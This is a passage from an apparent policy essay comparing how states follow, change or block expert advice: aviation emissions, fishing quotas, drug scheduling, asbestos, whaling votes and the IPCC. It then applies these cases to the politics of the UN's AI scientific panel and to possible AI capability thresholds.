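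The Council paired the baseline with a concession on how airlines would share the cost. ICAO can require every airline to offset the same percentage of its emissions, based on the growth of the whole sector. For 2024 that was 15.4%, so an airline that emitted 10 million tonnes had to offset 1.54 million, whether or not it had grown. ICAO can instead base part of the requirement on each airline's own growth, which costs fast-growing airlines more. The 2016 agreement gave individual growth a weight of at least 20% from 2030 and at least 70% from 2033. The 2022 package cut that weight to zero until 2033 and to 15% from then on. ICAO staff described this as compensation for the stricter baseline. African and Arab states had asked ICAO to remove the individual factor completely, so they got most of what they wanted on this point.

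If the Assembly had agreed on nothing, the original average would have applied again from 2024, at 72% of 2019 emissions, so states that wanted 100% also had a good reason to accept 85%. According to *Changes to UN aviation emissions deal near approval*, approval became easier when IATA, the airlines' international association, accepted the compromise after first challenging it.

The Assembly adopted the package, and only China and Russia entered reservations, or formal objections. The campaign group Transport & Environment estimated that offsets would add €1.70 to the price of a ticket from Europe to the United States under the package, compared with €2.40 under the original formula. The Environmental Defense Fund thought the deal had at least "averted backsliding", which is fair when the deal is compared with the pilot phase's 100% baseline.

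CORSIA is the clearest case so far of states choosing the value of an international limit themselves. But its baseline determines how much airlines pay, which is reasonable to settle by bargaining, and was never a scientific estimate of a safe level. States did not dispute the emissions data or ask CAEP to change its estimates. The 2022 decision is therefore evidence that governments will change a number that determines their costs, but much weaker evidence that they would tamper with an assessment of danger.

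The compromise has lasted. In 2025 China asked for reviews that could revise the baseline, and Pakistan pointed to the cost to developing countries (ICAO's *Draft Text for the Report on Agenda Item 17* (2025)). The Assembly kept the baseline at 85%, and ICAO (2025) announced that for the first time no state had entered a reservation to its environmental resolutions. IATA now expects airlines to owe between 169.5 and 214.8 million tonnes of offsets for 2024 to 2026 (ATC News' *CORSIA* (2026)).

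### The opt-out as the price of majority voting

Governments can tolerate a two-thirds vote at ICAO partly because the losing side does not have to comply. Without this opt-out, set out in Article 38, many would probably have insisted on consensus, or on ratifying each change themselves. ICAO can therefore adopt a standard that a few states dislike without waiting years to persuade them.

The effect of the right to opt out on compliance depends on how other states can respond. If a country accepts inaccurate altimeters, its neighbours can keep its aircraft out of airspace where precision matters, so few governments would want the exemption. A country that exports airliners has a strong reason to apply the CO2 standard, since foreign buyers need aircraft that their own regulators will accept. A country that only imports airliners has less to lose by declaring a difference, but it has little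 influence over their design.

Offsetting is much more vulnerable to opt-outs, because a state that stays out saves its airlines money while everyone shares the climate damage. Participation in CORSIA is voluntary until the end of 2026. The number of participating states rose from 88 in 2021 to 130 in 2026, but several of the largest aviation markets stayed out. T&E's *UN body ICAO hails empty goal and cheap offsetting scheme* listed China, Russia, Brazil and India among them in 2022. The scheme covers a route only if the states at both ends take part, so each absence also exempts foreign airlines on routes to and from that state. This prevents unfair competition on those routes but leaves more emissions without offsets.

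From 2027, the 2016 agreement makes participation compulsory for most states with a large share of international air traffic. IATA expects the scheme to cover about 85% of the sector's global emissions from then on, according to Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026). China is due to join in 2027, and its airlines will then have to pay for offsets under a baseline that its government objected to in 2022 and asked to revisit in 2025.

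## How far votes depart from scientific advice

Fishing quotas can show how far states depart from expert advice, because scientists recommend a maximum catch in tonnes and governments set one in the same unit, so the difference can be calculated. The bargaining over CORSIA's baseline cannot show this, because nobody had a scientific estimate of the correct baseline.

### Bluefin tuna

The governments in the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) set a total allowable catch for each fish stock they manage. In 2008 ICCAT's scientists advised a catch of at most 15,000 tonnes a year for bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean. The governments allowed 22,000 tonnes for 2009, 47% more than the scientists advised.

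A year later they cut the quota for 2010 to 13,500 tonnes, and the European Commission (2009) welcomed the decision as part of a set of plans in line with the latest science. ICCAT's chairman, Fabio Hazin, called the new quota "in full conformity with the scientific advice", according to Infosamak (2009), a fisheries information service. Environmental groups had wanted a quota of zero. Rebecca Lent, the head of the American delegation, said in a statement from NOAA (2009), the US ocean agency, that the science pointed to a quota of 8,000 tonnes or less if the stock was to have a high probability of recovering by 2023.

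Hazin and Lent could both appeal to the science because the right quota depended on how likely recovery had to be. Someone has to choose that probability before anyone can measure how far a quota departs from the advice. But the previous year's quota of 22,000 tonnes exceeded even the top of the range the scientists had offered.

The stock later recovered, and the quota reached 36,000 tonnes in 2022. This doesn't vindicate the 2009 decision, because the recovery followed deep cuts.

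### Fifteen years of European quotas

A single fish stock could be an exception, so a study of many stocks is more informative. In *Landing the blame*, Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016) collected about 3,000 quota decisions that European Union fisheries ministers made from 2001 to 2015. They could compare about half of these with recommendations from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, the main scientific adviser on fish stocks in the north-east Atlantic.

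Ministers exceeded scientific advice by an average of 20%, or about 471,000 tonnes a year. The excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but ministers set about seven in ten quotas above the advice throughout the period.

Carpenter and colleagues treated any quota below the advice as if it matched the advice, so their method gives a somewhat larger excess than a simple comparison of totals would. Suppose scientists recommend 100 tonnes for each of two stocks, and ministers set 80 for one and 120 for the other. The total matches the advice, but the method gives an excess of 10%. This is reasonable, since sparing one species does not necessarily help another. The researchers also had to assume how advice for one area of sea translated into quotas for another, because the European Commission did not provide its own method when they formally asked for it.

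The way countries share quotas helps to explain the excess. Each country gets a fixed percentage of the total for a stock, based on its historical catches. A minister whose country has a 20% share and who wants another 1,000 tonnes must either trade with another country or get the total raised by 5,000 tonnes. Raising the total gives the other countries more fish too, so few ministers have a reason to object. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said the arguments were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

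Ministers also exceeded the advice most where it called for the deepest cuts. Spain and Portugal, which faced those cuts, received quotas 37% above the advice, compared with 10% for Finland, where the advice on average allowed an increase. Across countries, the size of the advised change accounted for about half of the variation in how far quotas exceeded the advice. An earlier study of 1984 to 1992, cited by Carpenter and colleagues, found that ministers followed the advice well only when it called for small changes.

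The improvement did not continue steadily. Ministers set 55 of 120 quotas for 2019 above the advice, according to a later study by the New Economics Foundation, the think tank where Carpenter worked, as reported by Saving Seafood (2019). The average excess was 16%, up from 9% the year before. By then, ministers were a year from the 2020 legal deadline for ending overfishing, which they had accepted in 2013.

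### A formula for the quota

In November 2022 ICCAT tried to remove most of the bargaining over the bluefin quota by adopting a management procedure, a formula that turns new data on the stock into a catch limit. Governments first set goals, which for bluefin were a healthy stock, a low risk of collapse, stable quotas and a good catch. Scientists then test many candidate formulas in computer simulations of different versions of the stock, including some in which fish breed less successfully than expected. Finally, governments choose a formula and agree to set quotas by it. ICCAT (2022) justified the change by saying that simulation-tested formulas are more robust and more precautionary than conventional stock assessments, and better at keeping quotas stable.

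The governments also had to state how much risk they accepted. A report to another tuna commission, CCSBT (2023), gives the target as a 60% probability that the stock is in the "green zone", where it is neither depleted nor under too much fishing pressure. They therefore accepted up to a 40% chance of missing that goal. Critics who think this is too high can at least see the number. In 2009, Hazin and Lent had disagreed about a probability that could not be seen from the quota itself.

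A formula changes what a government has to argue for, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the quota must rise or fall in proportion to a survey of the stock, but by no more than 20% at a time. If the quota is 40,000 tonnes and the survey rises by 10%, the next quota is 44,000. If the survey falls by 30%, the limit applies and the quota falls to 32,000. A government that wants 35,000 then has to persuade the others to abandon a formula they all accepted before they knew what quota it would set, rather than just ask for a smaller cut.

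The best evidence that governments will comply comes from another species, North Atlantic albacore. They adopted an interim rule for it in 2017 and a full management procedure in 2021, and have since accepted the catch limits it produced, according to ICCAT. A separate protocol defines the exceptional circumstances in which they may set those limits aside. The bluefin procedure set annual quotas for 2023 to 2025, according to NOAA Fisheries (2023). The first eastern quota was 40,570 tonnes, an increase of 13%, while the western quota stayed at 2,726 tonnes. Governments will find it harder to comply the first time the procedure requires a large cut.

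### Drugs and asbestos: accept or reject

Under some treaties, such as the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, states can only accept or reject the experts' proposal. A WHO expert committee assesses a drug and recommends how strictly to control it, and the 53 states on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs then decide.

In January 2019 the WHO committee made six recommendations on cannabis (O'Brien and Brown, 2020). The most prominent was to remove it from Schedule IV of the treaty, a list of particularly dangerous drugs with little medical use. The committee had found no evidence that cannabis was "particularly liable to produce ill-effects" like those of the other drugs on the list, and it noted signs of medical benefit (Health Policy Watch). On 2 December 2020, after several delays, states voted 27 to 25 for removal, with one abstention (Commission on Narcotic Drugs, 2021). Cannabis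 was also listed separately in Schedule I (UNODC, 2020), and it stayed there under strict controls. The Commission did not adopt the other five recommendations.

The one success would have failed under a different voting rule. The 1961 treaty requires only a simple majority of those voting. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 requires two thirds of all the Commission's members to approve a change, which is 36 votes, nine more than the 27 cast in favour.

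The 1971 treaty also draws an unusually clear line between risk assessment and risk management. It makes WHO's assessments "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but lets states weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors when they decide on controls. A government can therefore vote against a recommendation without disputing the science.

The cannabis vote was unusual for the Commission. Most WHO recommendations concern newer drugs that few people have heard of. In March 2025 the Commission followed WHO's advice to control six more substances, including four nitazenes, a group of very potent synthetic opioids. Governments have much less reason to disagree about nitazenes than about cannabis, which some have legalised and others punish severely.

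The consensus requirement has produced a much longer deadlock over chrysotile, or white asbestos, which causes cancer. Under the Rotterdam Convention, exporters may ship listed hazardous chemicals only with the importing country's informed consent. The treaty's expert committee found that chrysotile met the criteria for listing, and the parties first considered it in 2006. But listing requires consensus, and a small group of states, including the major producers Russia and Kazakhstan, has blocked it ever since, most recently at the spring 2025 meeting. A three-quarters majority can amend the treaty's main text as a last resort, but no majority can add a chemical to the list.

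The experts' finding on chrysotile has survived two decades of opposition, but importing countries have gone without the protection it was supposed to trigger.

### Aid and votes on whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) offers evidence of why individual states vote as they do, which comparing advice with decisions doesn't reveal, because its members argued over the same question for decades and voted publicly. In 1982 they suspended commercial whaling by the required three-quarters majority. Any country can join for a modest fee and receives one vote. Membership grew from 40 in 1991 to 70 in 2006, and even landlocked countries took sides. Mongolia and Mali voted with Japan, which wanted to resume whaling, while Switzerland and Luxembourg voted against Japan.

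Dippel (2015), in *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations*, tested whether foreign aid followed the votes. He compared how aid from Japan and aid from the three main donors on the other side, the United States, Britain and France, changed when a poorer country began voting with Japan. Aid from all four donors might rise if the country simply became more involved in world affairs, so he looked for aid from the two sides moving in opposite directions, which is harder to explain without the votes.

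Japanese aid rose by about $9 per inhabitant in the year after a country joined Japan's side and by another $9 the year after that, then stayed at that level. For an island of 100,000 people, an extra $18 each comes to $1.8 million a year. For comparison, Japan gave an average of about $7 per inhabitant across all 148 recipient countries.

Aid from the anti-whaling donors fell by about $19 per inhabitant, but the decline had started before the countries changed sides. Some of them may have turned to Japan because they were already losing Western aid, so the evidence that Western donors punished them is weaker than the evidence that Japan rewarded them. Even the evidence on Japan depends heavily on a few small Caribbean islands, and a pattern in aid cannot prove that any government made a bargain. But the study is more convincing than two earlier ones, which examined only Japan's aid. Their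 results disappeared when Dippel reran the analyses with standard statistical checks.

Vote buying seems to happen in more powerful bodies too. Vreeland (2018), in *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, examined votes in the UN Security Council from 1960 to 2015 and concluded that the United States had used its own aid and International Monetary Fund loans to buy other members' votes. The loans are useful when American voters would dislike open support for the country receiving them.

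Japan was accused of buying votes, but its side never came close to the three quarters needed to end the ban on commercial whaling. In 2006 it won a simple majority for a declaration that criticised the IWC's approach as unscientific, though this did not change the rules. Japan also proposed secret ballots every year from 2001 to 2006, which would have prevented it from checking whether it had received any votes it had bought. Dippel suggests that secrecy might still have made votes cheaper by protecting governments from their own anti-whaling public.

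The declaration's argument about the science had some merit. The IWC's scientists had developed a cautious formula for catch limits, much like the later one for tuna, and the Commission accepted it in 1994. But the Commission has never used it to set a commercial quota, because many members oppose killing whales even when the population could withstand it. States were stricter than their experts in this case, and the formula could not settle their disagreement over whether to allow any catch.

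### Threats before the shipping vote

States reportedly faced threats rather than offers of aid before the IMO voted in October 2025 on the Net-Zero Framework for shipping. They had negotiated the framework among themselves over several years, and it was not a recommendation from an expert body. The vote therefore shows how well a majority withstands pressure, not how closely states follow scientific advice.

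In April 2025, 63 states voted for the framework and 16 against, according to *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (Schuler, 2025). Six months later, the motion to adjourn passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 states abstaining and eight absent (Lloyd's List, *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*). At least 14 of the 63 April supporters therefore did not vote against adjourning. China, which had supported the framework, voted to adjourn. Greece, Cyprus and Japan abstained (Argus, *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing*, 2025). If four states had switched from yes to no, the vote would have been tied at 53 and the motion would have failed.

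A week before the expected vote on adoption, three American cabinet members publicly threatened supporters of the framework with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials. For *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, Friedman, Bearak and Smialek spoke to nine diplomats who described private threats as well. A European diplomat told them the United States had warned the Philippines that its sailors could lose the right to come ashore in American ports. E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* cited eight European sources who said negotiators had reported threats of personal consequences. American officials denied threatening or intimidating individual diplomats but acknowledged working to defeat the measure. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said he had spoken with officials in about 20 countries.

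The number of votes this changed is harder to determine. Researchers at University College London judged that American and Saudi pressure was central but that the causes of the shift were difficult to separate (India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*). The following week, many countries that had been negative about adoption resumed negotiating the details of how the framework would work. This suggests that at least some of them objected less to the content than their votes implied.

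A count of states also leaves out part of the dispute. Under the tacit acceptance procedure, governments with half of the world's shipping tonnage can overturn an amendment after its adoption, and The Maritime Executive reported that supporters feared they would not win convincingly enough. Renewable Matter reported that the United States had also sought to replace tacit with explicit acceptance, which would have required governments to approve the framework actively. According to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025), the session had also been due to adopt limits on air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic, but the adjournment prevented a decision.

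In September 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) described the framework as largely intact despite efforts by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it. In December, however, states approved an outline that reopened its main numbers. The framework had two sets of emissions targets, and the price a ship paid depended on which it missed. The outline has a single set that later splits in two, but Carbon Brief reports that it specifies neither the date of the split nor the new targets. Shipowners that miss the targets could invest in green projects, and possibly profit from them, instead of paying into a common fund. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and the first compliance period would start in 2030 (Gao).

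The October 2025 motion only postponed a decision, but the delay gave opponents time to renegotiate its content. At Codex, by contrast, the ractopamine limits passed unchanged after four years of delay. One likely reason is that an expert committee backed the Codex limits, while the shipping targets were already a compromise between states, which the states could replace with another.

### When states follow, change or block advice

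The cases with expert advice differ both in what states could do with it and in how many of them had to agree.

| Decision | What states could choose | Agreement needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern bluefin quota for 2009 | Any tonnage | Usually consensus | 47% above the maximum advised |
| EU fishing quotas, 2001–2015 | Any tonnage | Qualified majority | 20% above advice on average |
| Albacore quotas since 2021 | The formula's result, or an exception | Usually consensus | Formula followed |
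| WHO advice on cannabis, 2020 | Accept or reject | Simple majority for the main proposal | One of six recommendations adopted |
| Chrysotile since 2006 | Accept or reject | Consensus | Never listed |

States changed the recommended number when they could choose any point on a scale and a slightly higher one would bring in money at home. A minister can defend a quota 10% above the advice as a reasonable compromise. Listing chrysotile asbestos is a yes-or-no decision with no such compromise, so opponents try to prevent a decision. Their success depends largely on the voting rule: a two-vote majority was enough to reschedule cannabis, while the consensus rule let a handful of producer states hold up the listing of chrysotile for two decades.

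The consequences of failing to agree also matter. If states fail to list a chemical, exporters carry on as before, which is what the opponents want. Fisheries ministers, however, have to set quotas for the coming year so that fleets can fish. They nearly always reach a decision, but partly by allowing larger catches than scientists advise.

Under every rule, governments seem more willing to follow scientific advice when it requires less sacrifice. European ministers accepted small changes more readily than large ones, and ICCAT's governments committed to a formula for bluefin only when the stock had recovered and the formula allowed a larger catch. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the recent compliance with the advice is due to the formula and how much to the abundance of fish.

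All of this evidence has a selection problem, because researchers and journalists study contested decisions. Suppose states receive 100 recommendations, adopt 90 without dispute and reject five of the other ten. Someone who studied only the disputes would report that states reject half of the advice they receive, when the true figure is 5%. Codex adopts dozens of standards a year that few people write about, and Dippel chose the IWC because the main aid donors had split into two fixed camps there.

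A count of rejected advice can also understate how far states depart from the science. A committee that expects states to reject a strict limit may recommend a looser one, and a government that expects to lose may never ask for an assessment. The European fisheries study avoids part of the problem because it includes every quota that could be matched with advice, whether or not it was disputed. About three in ten of those quotas were at or below the level the scientists had recommended.

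## Why expert bodies are not free of politics

Some philosophers of science argue that experts cannot set a threshold without deciding which mistakes matter most. Critics of expert bodies also ask who picks the members, who pays them, and who authorised them to decide how much danger other people should accept. Comparisons of votes with scientific advice assume that the advice is neutral. If it were, the obvious way to prevent politicisation would be to let experts set the limit without states.

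### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner made the philosophical objection in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we want to be far more certain that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk.

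A committee's values affect how probable danger must be before it should restrict a model. Suppose a model is dangerous with probability p, and a committee must either clear it or restrict it. Clearing a dangerous model causes a loss M, and restricting a safe one causes a loss F. The expected loss is p × M if the committee clears the model and (1 − p) × F if it restricts it, so it should restrict the model whenever p is above F/(F + M). If a missed danger is four times as bad as a false alarm, this cut-off is 20%. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off is 1%. Two committees that agree on the facts and both put the probability at 10% could therefore reach opposite verdicts because they weigh the two errors differently.

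Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report the probability and let whoever acts on it weigh the losses. He added that people use the same finding for many decisions with different stakes, so no single cut-off could suit them all. On this view, an expert body would report the 10%, and states would choose between 1% and 20%. Separating risk assessment from risk management is an attempt to do roughly this.

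Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the claim that the probability is 10%, and so has judged the evidence for that claim sufficient. Jeffrey thought this confused holding a degree of belief with accepting a hypothesis about it.

Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make many value judgements before they have any probability to report. One of her examples was a 1978 study that looked for liver tumours in rats exposed to dioxin. Pathologists later re-examined the slides twice, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once for the paper industry, whose mills released dioxin, and the tumour counts differed each time. When a growth is borderline, calling it malignant lowers the risk of missing a carcinogen but raises the risk of needless regulation.

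AI evaluators face similar choices. Suppose they ask 80 novices to plan a dangerous laboratory procedure and let half of them use the model. Eight of the 40 with the model succeed, compared with three of the other 40. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 10% of the time. Under the usual 5% rule, the evaluators would report no significant effect, although the success rate more than doubled. That rule guards against false alarms, but missing a real effect may be the more serious mistake here. The evaluators would also have to decide what counted as success and how much training a "novice" could have.

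They could avoid the 5% rule by publishing the counts, as Jeffrey's reply suggests, but they would still have to decide what counted as success. Katie Steele argued in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) that even the wording of a probability can involve a choice. Climate scientists use "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. An author who thinks the true figure is around 90% has to pick one of these terms, and may reasonably consider which error would mislead governments more.

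Jeffrey's reply therefore works for the largest value choice, the final cut-off, but less well for the smaller ones made in producing the estimate. JECFA and EFSA disagreed about whether six volunteers were enough to support a safe intake of ractopamine, and reporting a probability would not have settled the disagreement. An expert body can at least publish its judgements and show how much the answer would change under different ones.

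### Who chooses and pays the experts

If some value choices remain with the experts, it matters who they are and who pays them. The WHO learned this after it declared a flu pandemic in June 2009. The declaration activated vaccine contracts that some governments had signed in advance, and the virus turned out milder than many had feared. A year later, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the medical journal BMJ that scientists who helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had done paid work for companies that made them. The WHO had not published these interests. It had also kept secret the names of the committee members who advised it on declaring the pandemic, saying this protected them from outside pressure.

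In 2011, an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg, an American health policy scholar, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. But it criticised the WHO's procedures for handling conflicts of interest and recommended publishing the names and relevant ties of emergency committee members when they are appointed. The WHO now publishes the members' names. The case is better evidence that secrecy does harm than that the advice was biased, because outsiders could not check the committee's independence while it was advising the WHO.

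Expert bodies still differ in how they handle members' declarations of interests. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares three international bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' individual declarations in a searchable database, and the WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps the declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them.

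Disclosure alone will not solve the problem for AI, because much of the expertise is inside the companies that a threshold would bind. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. They also design most of the methods for testing the safety of their own models, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. A committee that excluded everyone with industry ties would lose many of the people who know how the newest models behave, and it would still depend on the companies' data.

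Companies can also gain influence less directly. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the International Telecommunication Union launched an AI commission in July 2026 with more than 40 founding members, including figures from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Regulators who rarely meet an independent specialist may come to share the industry's view of what is feasible, even if nobody has paid them.

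### Politics in the making of the UN's AI panel

When states created the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, they argued over how much influence governments should have over it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and some role in guiding how the panel was run. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. States agreed much more widely on protecting the panel from technology companies. They could not agree on detailed principles, so on 26 August 2025 they adopted a vague text without a vote and left the panel to work out its own rules of procedure.

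The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for a panel of 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel therefore has no power to set a threshold and is not supposed to recommend one. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose their conflicts of interest, which a June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) had only encouraged them to do.

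More than 2,600 people applied to join the artificial intelligence panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly voted on the whole list on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 members voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote.

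The United States had asked for the vote on the UN's AI science panel. Its delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The concern about authority is hard to apply to a panel that can only write reports, and two of its members are American. The complaint about selection is stronger, because three UN bodies reviewed the applications and governments then had to accept or reject a finished list.

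Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Ukraine is at war with Russia and had its own reasons to object, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* does describe Neznamov as a managing director at the bank, Sberbank, and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. The same list includes one employee each from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce, who together make up a tenth of the panel. Oweke doubts that the panel can be fully protected from the industry's influence.

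The panel first met on 3 March and published its preliminary report in July. On thresholds, the members observed that developers set their own limits for dangerous models "without standardized evaluation or external verification". The members broadly agreed with the report, but none had to endorse every point.

Tucker and colleagues criticised this arrangement, arguing that the panel had smoothed over disagreement when states had asked it to document disagreement as well as consensus. They also noted that the panel warned against relying on developers' assessments of their own models but based many of its claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers. They could not tell why catastrophic risks from frontier models got more attention than the harms of existing systems, a ranking that matched the research interests of some prominent members. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had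 served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the panel tried to be neutral but made a political choice when it defined AI, because its definition leaves out the people who design and train the systems. This is weak evidence of bias, since a definition need not list everyone responsible for a technology. But Salvaggio is right that a definition can affect whom policymakers later hold accountable.

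The panel's funding is another concern. Its named donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. They found no published amounts or conditions for the donations and no individual declarations of interest, but stressed that this was not evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed companies it assessed. Four members' public biographies already reveal a salary from a developer, which is a more direct interest than a shared donor.

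Members also differ in public over how to talk about extreme risks. On 21 September 2026, a reporter asked several of them about former employees of AI companies who had warned that the technology could kill everyone. AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, as replying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist and the panel's co-chair, objected to a debate in which AI either ends humanity or hardly matters. The other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which he said experts still disagree about. He wanted a calm discussion that covered both the severity of the risks and the uncertainty.

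All three rejected alarmist language, so they differed in emphasis. But the difference is also a case of inductive risk, because how prominently to report a plausible but unproven catastrophe depends on whether a false alarm or a missed warning would be worse. Barral and Bengio both have a professional stake in the subject, though this doesn't make their views wrong. Barral's employer would bear some of the harm from a false alarm, and Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI.

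### When governments approve the wording

Governments can also influence experts' findings after they are written. The best-known example is the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Its scientists write long chapters and a short summary for policymakers, and experts and governments comment on the drafts. Delegates from its 195 member states then go through the summary line by line with the authors and must reach consensus on every sentence. If delegates cannot agree on a passage, a smaller group tries to reword it. The authors can refuse wording that the chapters do not support. Governments accept the chapters as a whole without editing each line.

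*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), by Katharine Mach and colleagues, found that government review and approval usually made the summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in recent reports. In the one summary that the researchers traced through every stage, its authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, in response to written comments. Changes at the meeting tended to add examples, policy relevance and detail about the experts' judgements. The researchers concluded that the benefits seemed to outweigh the drawbacks, though some of them had worked on IPCC reports.

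They also found that text shrank when it was politically sensitive and governments could not agree on it. In April 2014, this happened to a section on international climate cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist and one of its lead authors, complained afterwards that delegates had removed almost three quarters of the text, including nearly everything that made any single government uncomfortable. Delegates also cut figures that grouped emissions by countries' income. The material stayed in the underlying report, which fewer ministers would read.

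When states must approve each sentence of an expert body's summary by consensus, any state can block a sentence but cannot insert a false finding. The summary is therefore more likely to leave out a true finding than to include a false one. For an AI threshold, an omission could be serious if the missing sentence described a dangerous ability.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) recommends a process similar to the IPCC's for a broad UN report on AI, on the grounds that governments would be more likely to act on conclusions they had helped to write. But an IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of understating climate impacts for the sake of compromise. The paper therefore also recommends that independent scientists write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI.

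An international report of that kind already existed. Britain had commissioned it in 2023 and given its chair, Bengio, full editorial control. Government nominees could comment and record dissent, and the Irish representative objected that the tone was "excessively negative". Readers can see a recorded objection and still read the disputed text, whereas under the IPCC's rule the text may be removed.

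The UN's AI panel has no equivalent of the IPCC's approval meeting. The UN's FAQ says the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", which helps explain how it published a report within about four months of its first meeting. States still have some influence, because the General Assembly appoints the members and may reconsider the panel's terms when it reviews its wider digital agreement in 2027. That prospect gives the panel a reason to avoid offending too many governments.

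### A say for those who bear the risk

Even an expert body that had no conflicts of interest and published every assumption would have no special knowledge of how much danger people in other countries should accept. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, drew attention to who makes such decisions. It examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the G7's and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Seven rich countries took part in all of them, and 118 states, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

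The count somewhat exaggerates the exclusion. Some of the seven initiatives came from groups with restricted membership, and the sample omitted UN agreements such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states adopted. But the 118 states make up about 61% of the UN's membership, and they were absent from the most detailed discussions of frontier models.

The argument for including poorer countries is that people who bear a risk should help decide how much of it is acceptable. A disease engineered with the help of an AI model would spread beyond the country where the developer released the model. The UN panel judged that poorer countries are disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI because they have fewer resources to limit the damage. If a committee drawn from a few rich countries decided how much risk to tolerate, many of the people most exposed to it would have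 no say.

Wider representation could also improve the estimate. The panel noted that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. It gave the example of an AI-assisted scam in East Africa that uses mobile payments and local languages. An evaluation team in California could easily miss such a scam. A Kenyan specialist contributes evidence on these points, which is a reason to include more countries on the expert body itself.

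Deciding who counts as affected is harder. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision, taken seriously, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. If a strict AI threshold delayed a medical model, patients who might have benefited from it would also have a claim to be heard, as would the workers and investors of the company that built it.

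Governments do not always represent the people at risk well. Some are not elected, and others may care more about attracting a data centre than about a small chance of catastrophe. With one vote per state, a simple majority of the UN's members can represent less than a tenth of the world's population. The argument that people exposed to a risk should have a say therefore supports including the public's interests more strongly than it supports one vote per state. It also applies only to deciding how much risk is acceptable, and does not justify voting on what a model is capable of.

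## What would happen to an AI capability limit put to a vote

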